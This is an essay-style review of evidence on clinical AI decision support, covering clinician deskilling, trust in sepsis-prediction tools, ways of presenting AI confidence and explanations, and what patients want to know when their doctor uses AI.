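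*Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports the cardiologist Topol's reply that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. Emanuel accepts that few studies took place in real clinics, and blames this on the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes a similar caution in its comparison of physicians and AI, that most of the studies it lists used written cases, which do not establish that AI is safe or effective in patient care.

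In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Ranji adds that performing the steps of care well does not guarantee better health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which an AI tool improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it cannot show what AI would have achieved alone, but it does show why comparing diagnostic scores is not enough to justify removing the clinician.

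The AMA's chief executive, Whyte, objects that medicine is more than a set of tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. This is a fair question about what patients want, but it does not address a claim about five cognitive tasks. Most physicians agree with him. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep the final say over recommendations made with AI. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* found that 65.8% of about 2,700 physicians surveyed said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's clinical efficacy, though patients might rank the two differently.

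Physicians have a professional interest in the outcome, and two of the *JAMA* article's four authors have a financial one. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These interests don't prove either side wrong, but they are a good reason to insist on trials that compare AI alone, physicians alone and the two together on the same patients.

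The Copenhagen case shows what such a trial would have to measure. Amann and colleagues write that patients might arguably do better if dispatchers had no part in recognising arrests. The network would have found more arrests, and sooner. It would also have raised about 4,400 false alarms, compared with roughly 670 for the dispatchers, and missed 15% of arrests, with no dispatcher trying to recognise them. Whether patients would benefit overall depends on how the false alarms affect the response to other emergencies, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

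If no clinician takes part, the decision becomes algorithm-determined, and the tool has no clinician to give reasons to. US law already treats software that advises patients directly as a device. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have proposed, according to Axios, that regulators license autonomous clinical AI much as they license doctors. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA considered evaluating devices based on generative AI in a similar way to physicians. Under either idea, permission for an AI system to practise would depend mainly on its performance.

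### Losing the skill to check

Emanuel and colleagues expect physicians to become worse at checking AI because they will get less practice working without it. In the calculation above, a clinician raises accuracy by two percentage points when using a tool that is 80% accurate. If the clinician's skill declined and they caught 40% of the tool's errors instead of 50%, that gain would disappear.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without such a tool at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced one.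 Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

A drop of six percentage points is large, and the doctors were experienced, so the result deserves attention. But the study was observational, and patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the usual markers were missing, which would be easier to reverse, though that hardly helps a patient whose adenoma was missed.

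The finding can support arguments for or against removing clinicians. If practice with AI weakens clinicians' ability to find what it misses, they are a poorer safeguard than regulators assume. But they are the only backup when the tool is unavailable. Participants in a survey on emergency care, *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, feared that physicians who rely on AI would be helpless when it breaks down. Emanuel agrees that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI during a power failure or a cyberattack.

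The Polish study could not establish whether giving reasons would slow the loss of skill. A marker on a video shows doctors where to look but teaches them little about why. A tool like AI Consult comments only after clinicians have recorded their own findings or plans, so they keep practising the judgement they may one day need without the tool. This takes more of their time than accepting an answer.

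## What besides an explanation can justify trust?

A clinician who lacks the time or the skill to check a tool's advice needs some other reason to rely on it. Doctors trust laboratory results because regulators make laboratories prove that their tests are reliable and because past results have usually been right. Some hospitals have tried to build similar trust in tools that predict sepsis.

### Sepsis Watch

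Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in late 2018. Every hour, a neural network estimates each adult patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Its scores come with no explanation. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team developed the tool and why they did not try to explain individual predictions. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis and only partly understand its causes, so they have no agreed account to check an explanation against. The recommended treatment is also the same whatever the cause.

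The team focused on how staff would use the scores. Under an earlier system, some patients set off more than 100 pop-up alerts a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team follows the scores on a tablet and phones the physician in charge of each high-risk patient, who decides whether to treat. The model's positive predictive value at the high-risk threshold was only 20%, not much better than in Copenhagen. But the nurses soon began to read a patient's record before phoning so that they could answer the physician's questions, a step the designers had not planned.

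The reasons the physicians heard therefore came from the nurse and the record, not from the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation, even though a model's output does not, and that getting from the output to the decision takes considerable work. At Duke, the nurses did much of that work.

The team also gave staff evidence about the tool. They trained the model on Duke's own patients, compared it with other methods and ran it silently for three months before launch. In a one-page Model Facts sheet, they told clinicians that the scores came without a rationale and warned them not to use the tool in intensive care without further testing. A committee of hospital leaders met every month, an external board monitored safety, and the clinical team talked openly about switching the tool off if care did not improve.

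This account comes from the developers and includes no results for patients. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven physicians and eight nurses about Sepsis Watch and heard more doubts. The nurses came to trust the tool as they watched it pick out patients who did have sepsis, but the physicians trusted it less. They sometimes asked a nurse why a patient who looked well had a high score, and the nurse could not tell them. Some nurses felt uneasy about calling with so little information and waited for more data, which could delay treatment. The lack of explanations caused these problems even though the hospital had prepared carefully.

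One physician noticed that a call followed about an hour after every order for blood cultures. Doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can look accurate while only reflecting the doctors' suspicions. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic, seems to have had this fault. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an independent evaluation of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, which found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

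Testing a tool on local patients is therefore necessary but not enough, because a hospital could repeat the 87% result on its own data and still miss the problem. The test has to measure how often the tool is right before clinicians suspect the disease. A global explanation that ranked blood cultures near the top might have prompted someone to run that test.

### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used it at a 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly assumed it checked fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They did not think knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. TREWS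 could show which inputs mattered most, but they had little time to look.

The clinicians trusted the system for other reasons. They had seen how it behaved with different kinds of patient, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and they could question the developers and ask for changes. One physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. After feedback from clinicians, the developers also delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. A doctor at the bedside could then see that something was wrong, which made the alert easier to check without an explanation, though the warning came later.

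Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues write that with most systems, either users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff, as Duke did. The paper's affiliations include Bayesian Health, which sells such software. Clinicians at one hospital may also have been unusually receptive.

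The outcome data come from the same five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, researchers compared 4,220 whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with 2,657 whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients were not randomly assigned, although the 2026 commentary calls the study a trial. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may go unanswered because the team is overwhelmed, which could harm the patient with or without the tool. Because TREWS had flagged every patient in both groups, the comparison concerns how quickly clinicians responded and cannot show how many patients would have died without it.

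Better evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured what happened to patients or their care. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, with some 60,000 patients, in which in-hospital mortality was about 15% lower when wards switched on an electronic alert. That alert used qSOFA, a three-item score that a nurse can calculate mentally. A simple, fully understandable alert can evidently save lives if staff respond to it, so it is unclear how much the results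 of TREWS depend on its more complex model.

### Accuracy, confidence and past cases

Local testing and oversight can show that a tool is good enough to use on the ward, but a clinician also has to decide whether to believe it about a particular patient. The tool's overall accuracy is the simplest information to give, but it is of limited help. Suppose again that a tool is right for 80% of patients and a clinician for 70%. A clinician who knows only these two figures does best by always following the tool, and will then be right for 80% of patients.

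Case-level confidence allows a better policy. Suppose that the tool reports 95% confidence for half of the patients and 65% for the rest, and that these figures are accurate. If the clinician follows the tool for the first half and relies on their own judgement for the others, they will be right for 82.5% of patients. This assumes that the clinician is still right 70% of the time when the tool is unsure. If the same patients are hard for both, the gain disappears. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a similar result from an experiment on predicting people's incomes. Confidence scores helped participants to trust the AI when it was likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate, probably because they had little knowledge that the AI lacked.

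A model can be confident and wrong. Its record on similar patients provides a check because it comes from what happened to those patients, not from the model's own calculation. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Showing how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one improved decisions, particularly when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better.

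This result is promising but needs to be replicated. The abstract describes the 272 people only as "participants", so they may not have been clinicians. The journal, *Medical Research Archives*, labels the article as peer-reviewed, but its records show that the article was submitted on 25 September 2026 and published on 30 September, which left very little time for a serious review.

Hospitals would also have to decide what counts as a similar patient. A narrow definition makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer patients to learn from. If a tool was right for 12 of 20 earlier patients on dialysis, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If it was right for 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. A hospital may have almost no record for the rare cases in which a clinician most wants one.

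### Tools that decline to answer

If a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, it may be safest for a model to give no prediction. Its confidence may not identify such patients, since a network can assign high confidence to a prediction about a kind of patient it has never processed. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that measures how unusual a new patient's data are compared with stored data from past patients. If the data are too unusual, the model labels the case indeterminate instead of giving a risk.

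*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER. But this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of COMPOSER's abstentions from the effect of its alerts, or either from the effects of other changes at the hospitals.

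Other systems decide case by case whether to rely on the AI or the clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, trained on past cases with known outcomes. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, without missing more cancers. The clinicians did not know which cases the system would defer to them. In practice, a radiologist who receives only deferred cases may read them differently.

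A tool also needs to display a message when it abstains. If a sepsis tool abstains from assessing a patient and the screen stays blank, a nurse could take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine.

### Committing first, and weighing both sides

Designers can change how people use the tool instead of adding information about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to make a series of decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Some people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately, but they liked the designs less. Those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

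This protection may also lead clinicians to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read x-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it, which reduces over-reliance on the AI but increases under-reliance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the tool is.

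German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically said they listed possible diagnoses themselves before consulting a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." These are self-reports, and physicians in earlier experiments did not always know how much a tool had influenced them.

When a doctor forms an opinion before seeing an AI tool's, agreement between them should be more informative, but only if the two opinions rest on different evidence. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study in which experienced endoscopists classified bowel polyps correctly 75.2% of the time and an AI tool 71.6%. When they agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time. If there had been only two possible answers and their errors had been unrelated, that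 figure would have been about 88%. Evidently they often misjudged the same polyps, so the tool's agreement should give a doctor only modest reassurance.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more thorough change, in which tools stop recommending a single answer. The clinician would name the diagnoses worth considering, and the tool would set out the evidence for and against each, which it can express as likelihood ratios. A doctor deciding between pneumonia and heart failure would see which findings favour each condition, and would still make the diagnosis.

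Miller's paper is theoretical, but Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea outside medicine in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions with evidence on both sides than with a recommendation, though they also rejected slightly more good advice. The clinical evidence is still little more than Cabitza's experiment with ten clinicians. If a language model wrote the arguments on both sides, clinicians would still need evidence they could look up or see for themselves.

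### Training and feedback

Training is widely recommended as a remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, clinicians who had learned how developers build such models viewed them much more favourably. That is a change in opinion, and it could make over-reliance worse. The physicians in Qazi's trial had taken AI training, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

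Clinicians may learn more from experience with a particular tool than from a general course. Staff at Duke seem to have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted. But experience can also mislead, as it did in the Lyndsay syndrome experiment. Clinicians get better feedback on diagnosis than on treatment, because a later test can often show whether the tool was right.

The Duke physicians asked for this kind of feedback. They wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed but Sepsis Watch had caught. Reporting only those patients would raise trust even if the tool performed poorly. To help clinicians judge when to follow the tool, a hospital would also have to report its missed cases and false alarms. Sendak's team presented failures as well as successes at staff meetings.

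### The best support depends on the task

Several results may look contradictory because they come from different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar kinds of support on picture puzzles and on logic questions from a law school entrance test. In both experiments, the AI answered six of every ten questions correctly. The table shows how often participants rejected a wrong answer from the AI and found the right one.

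| Support shown with the AI's answer | AI errors corrected, picture puzzles | AI errors corrected, logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Reasons written by a language model | 16.2% | 47.5% |

The differences on the puzzles could be due to chance. On the logic questions, written reasons clearly did best, raising overall accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They were the only form of support that let people outperform the AI alone.

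A likely reason is that readers can check a logical argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is hard to check. Written reasons may similarly help more with a drug choice that depends on a guideline than with a shadow on a scan. But this is only a guess, because Cohen and colleagues used different language models for the two tasks and did not test clinicians. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also concludes that no single form of explanation is sufficient for every task.

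The user matters as well as the task. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a tool that showed how a patient's risk had changed, the factors behind it and a written recommendation. Junior clinicians used the display to organise their analysis, while senior ones clicked through the data to challenge the tool. Their accuracy was about the same as without the tool, but they felt more confident. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, support from a language model raised junior specialists' rate of correct treatment decisions from 67% to 83%, but experts did not improve significantly.

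### Late in the shift

None of this support works if clinicians stop using the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. The trial ran for four weeks and included 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

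Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a physician with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, though a growing queue of patients may also have contributed. Neither explains the decline from week to week, unless shifts or queues grew longer over the weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that the tool was not worth the time it took. They still preferred it for some work, with odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations.

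Tired doctors will probably be quickest to skip designs that demand effort, such as those that ask them to commit to an answer or weigh evidence on both sides. Duke avoided part of this problem by having a nurse watch the scores, but not every hospital can afford a nurse for this.

### Matching the information to the user

The table suggests what to give four kinds of user. No experiment has compared these options across all four kinds, so the table is a starting point for testing.

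| User and decision | Most useful information | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher acting within seconds | The alert, how often such alerts are true, and one quick question to ask the caller | Judgement: the Copenhagen trial tested only the alert |
| Junior doctor making a diagnosis | A prompt to record an answer first, then the tool's suggestion with evidence the doctor can check | Partly experiments: tools can help juniors most and mislead them most, but the main test of committing first used lay people |
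| Specialist who disagrees with the tool | Its record on similar patients, and the evidence for and against both answers | Partly experiments: one on past records, not clearly with clinicians, and very small clinical ones on two-sided evidence |
| Clinician explaining a choice to a patient | The medical reasons for the choice, what the tool added, and how often it is right for similar patients | Judgement: the experiments measured clinicians' decisions, not their conversations with patients |

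## What do patients want to know about a tool their doctor uses?

A doctor who has used a tool can tell the patient that AI was involved, explain why the tool gave its advice, and make clear who is responsible for the decision. Surveys often group these three things under "transparency", but a patient may insist on a responsible doctor and have no interest in a chart of the model's inputs. People's answers also depend on what they would have to give up to get an explanation.

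### That AI was used

Most people say they want to know when their doctor uses AI. Platt, Nong and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 US adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), and more than 60% chose the strongest available answer in favour of notification. Doctors do not always tell them. *Medical AI needs bedside manners* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that 55% of professionals tell patients when they use AI and that 80% of patients want clearer information about its benefits and risks.

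Doctors who don't tell patients they use AI may fear that patients will think less of them, and some evidence supports that fear. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People who read about AI rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment, even if the doctor used AI only for administration. The differences were small, and readers learn very little about what the AI does from a line in an advertisement.

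People make finer distinctions when they are given more detail. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor they had not met. In some versions, an AI tool highlighted features in pictures of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second of their two experiments, with 570 participants, varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output together with the pictures or only after forming an opinion. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

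| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Feeling that their individual case was neglected | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlights, viewed with the pictures | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlights, viewed after forming an opinion | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, viewed with the pictures | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, viewed after forming an opinion | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

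Participants put more trust in a doctor who used AI highlights than in one who used no AI. They trusted the doctor less only if the tool suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had formed one. Telling patients just that "AI was involved" leaves out how the doctor used it, which mattered most to these participants.

Patients may not notice or remember how or when their doctor used AI. In the study by Schaffernak and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants who had otherwise answered attentively failed a question about one of these details. The researchers had deliberately made the details inconspicuous, and the pattern of results did not change when they included most of the people who failed. A patient who has just heard worrying news about their eyesight might remember even less.

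### Fear of being treated as an average

The third column of the table measures what Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge called "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), people's worry that an algorithm is less able than a person to take account of what is unique about them. In one experiment, the researchers offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. When a doctor was to make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when a computer was. The researchers had told both groups that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases.

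People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when people were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. Most of the work concerned machines that replaced the doctor, so this last result limits what it can show about decision support. The German experiment suggests that a milder form of the worry can return if the tool offers a diagnosis too early.

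A model can adjust its estimate to hundreds of facts about a patient, which may be more than a hurried doctor considers. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that AI cannot personalise care as a potential misconception. But a model can only use the facts it is given. The tool at the South Carolina HIV clinic might lack data on a patient's housing, and the Danish psychologists' tool could not use what applicants had written in their own words. It is therefore sensible for patients to ask whether the tool used information about their circumstances, and the doctor can answer with a list of the tool's inputs.

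### Doctors only seem easier to understand

People may demand more explanation from a tool than from a doctor because they think they already understand how doctors decide. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested this belief by asking participants to rate how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm would decide whether a mole was cancerous. Participants then wrote out the process and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell more among those who had tried to explain the doctor's process.

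So before they tried to give an explanation, people had overestimated how well they understood the doctor. In further experiments, people felt that they understood the doctor better than the algorithm, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. These five experiments had 2,699 participants. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. An explanation in search advertisements for a skin cancer app also made people more likely to click.

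This weakens the case for treating a patient's feeling of understanding as evidence that they have the information they need. A paragraph about how an algorithm compares moles can produce that feeling even if it leaves out how often the algorithm misses a melanoma, and even if the app is bad. The study also shows that patients accept a lot of opacity from doctors, usually without noticing. Some of the UK doctors Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed made a similar comparison and called clinical judgement itself a black box. One mentioned "a bit of instinct and gut to rely on" when reading an ECG.

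### Explanation or accuracy?

When researchers ask people whether explanations matter, most say yes. Two studies from 2021 made people choose between explanations and other benefits, and seem to have reached opposite conclusions.

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues report a choice experiment in which 1,027 Danish adults chose repeatedly between imaginary AI systems for hospitals. The systems differed in six features, including accuracy, explainability and whether a physician had final responsibility. The researchers estimated how much each feature influenced the choices. Physician responsibility had a weight of 46.8%, explainability 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy and two other features together made up the remaining 11.1%.

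In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues held two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence from experts and discuss a policy question before voting. The jurors chose between three AI systems. The most accurate gave no explanation, and the least accurate gave the fullest. Jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. They valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and deciding whether to offer offenders rehabilitation.

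Jurors treated the two cases differently because a rejected applicant can learn from an explanation and do better next time, whereas someone having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. They also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias.

The Danish result may look like a rejection of accuracy, but the weights in a choice experiment depend on the options on offer. The weight of a feature is the difference in appeal between its best and worst options, divided by the sum of these differences for all features. In an invented example, a physician's final responsibility is worth 4 units of appeal, a full explanation is worth 2.5 and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.1:

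| Range of accuracy on offer | Weight of responsibility | Weight of explanation | Weight of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 90% | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| 60% to 95% | 40% | 25% | 35% |

People have the same preferences in both rows and would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy for a full explanation. Accuracy gets a low weight in the first row only because the systems there barely differ in accuracy, so the Danish weights are not a general ranking of what people care about. Unlike the survey respondents, the jurors had five days to learn what poor accuracy could mean for a patient. But there were only 36 jurors, and the experts they heard may have influenced them.

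Rossi and colleagues surveyed 1,185 US adults in the summer of 2024 and offered them explanations with no apparent drawback. Each participant read descriptions of six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or start treatment for sepsis. The advice came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. Participants first read, in definitions of both tools, that a risk calculator can easily explain its result because it uses simple mathematics, and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used".

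For five of the six decisions, participants most often preferred a doctor with a risk calculator (46% to 54%). For depression, 42% preferred a doctor alone and 40% a doctor with a calculator. Only 18% to 21% preferred a doctor with AI. But the definitions did not mention accuracy, so participants had no reason to think they would give up accuracy by choosing the calculator. They may also have been reacting to the term "AI".

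People trusted a doctor alone most, although more of them preferred a doctor with a calculator. Compared with those for a doctor with a calculator, the odds of trusting the advice were 1.35 times as high for a doctor alone and 0.59 times as high for a doctor with AI. For the survey's reference group, white men born between 1945 and 1964 with average scores on the other measures, this works out to about 90% trusting a doctor alone, 86% a doctor with a calculator and 79% a doctor with AI, among those who either trusted or distrusted the advice about sepsis.

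The survey also shows that people think little about explanations unless asked about them. When participants described their concerns about AI in their own words, 1.8% mentioned transparency and 8.5% mentioned errors or accuracy. These figures are somewhat low because the researchers assigned each answer to only one category. Still, participants had just been reminded in the definition that AI cannot always explain itself, and few saw this as their main concern.

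### Healthy respondents and real patients

Most of these people were not facing the decision they were judging. Participants in the second German experiment were 25 on average, and 72% were women. Someone that age can easily imagine wanting a full account of how a tool works, but may want something else if they actually have a detached retina. Rossi and colleagues could not account for participants' own experience of the illnesses in the survey.

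Nelson, Pérez-Chada and colleagues interviewed 48 patients at dermatology clinics in Boston for *Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Screening* (2020). Two thirds of the patients had had skin cancer. Forty-five stressed that AI and doctors should work together, and 36 would recommend such a tool to family and friends. Healthy people say similar things, but the study was too small to show whether illness changes what people want, and these patients had not used a tool either.

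Patients' willingness to follow advice also depends on what the advice is. Rossi's participants were less willing to follow advice to go home from an emergency department with a low risk of worsening heart failure than to accept treatment for a relative with signs of sepsis. Schaffernak and colleagues suspect that people follow advice to act to be safe. They cite a study in which people trusted an AI's reading of a mammogram less than a doctor's but were still willing to have the biopsy it recommended. If they are right, patients may most want reasons when a tool advises doing nothing.

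### Which reasons satisfy patients

Patients and physicians may also prefer different kinds of explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news summary of a study based on clinical scenarios, reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations.

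*From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of automated buildings, suggests one possible reason. People compared explanations such as "the door is locked because it is before 8.30" with counterfactual ones. They preferred plain causes when they were short of time or not very interested, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation. A patient with a high risk of heart disease is likely to want to lower it and so may prefer a counterfactual, while a doctor with a queue of patients may be satisfied with the cause.

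An explanation that satisfies a patient could still lead her to do something dangerous. If she hears that her risk score would have been lower with a higher sodium level, she may conclude that she should eat more salt. The German heart specialists foresaw similar misunderstandings among their colleagues, and patients have less medical knowledge to catch them. A doctor would need to distinguish changes that improve the patient's health from those that only alter the score.

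People may also be judging the presentation of an explanation instead of its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students. Both groups seemed to prefer occlusion to SHAP. Occlusion removes one input at a time to see how the prediction changes. But some explanations were text and others were charts. After the researchers allowed for this, most of the difference disappeared, and what remained suggested that people preferred text. The finding on counterfactuals needs a similar check, because a counterfactual is naturally expressed as a sentence.

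For patients who have a doctor, the doctor's explanation may matter more than the tool's. Alam and Mueller interviewed physicians about how they explain a changed diagnosis. The physicians prepared patients for what might come later, adapted the information to the listener, argued from the details of the case, pointed to test results, and tried to build an emotional connection. Current tools can supply some of the material for the arguments, but the doctor still has to judge how much a particular patient wants to hear that day.

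Even a careful explanation may fail, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty accessing and understanding health information, as Ankolekar (2026) notes. Some patients now use chatbots to understand what their doctor said. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people said their appointments were too short for a detailed explanation, and they used AI to put brief or technical remarks into simpler words. Most said that AI had strengthened their trust in their doctor or left it unchanged, partly because the AI and the doctor often agreed. Such agreement is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right if both relied on the patient's description of the symptoms. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis also easily persuades lay people.

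According to Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, the philosophers Ploug and Holm think that patients need to know four things to contest a decision: how the tool uses personal data, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how large a part it played in the decision. A doctor could cover these without explaining the model's reasoning. But Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that accuracy figures mean little to most patients unless the doctor explains how they should affect the choice. Telling a patient "It's right about 18 times out of 20 for people like you, so we'll confirm it with a blood test" would do this better than quoting an AUC.

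### A person who can overrule the tool

The most consistent wish is for a responsible human. Physician responsibility had by far the highest weight in the Danish choice experiment, and Nelson's patients wanted doctors to stay involved. The largest recent survey, by the polling company Gallup and the non-profit organisation West Health, agrees with them. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports how comfortable 5,330 US adults were with different divisions of work:

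| Who decides | Comfortable for medical images | Comfortable for medication |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, but a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| AI alone | 13% | 11% |

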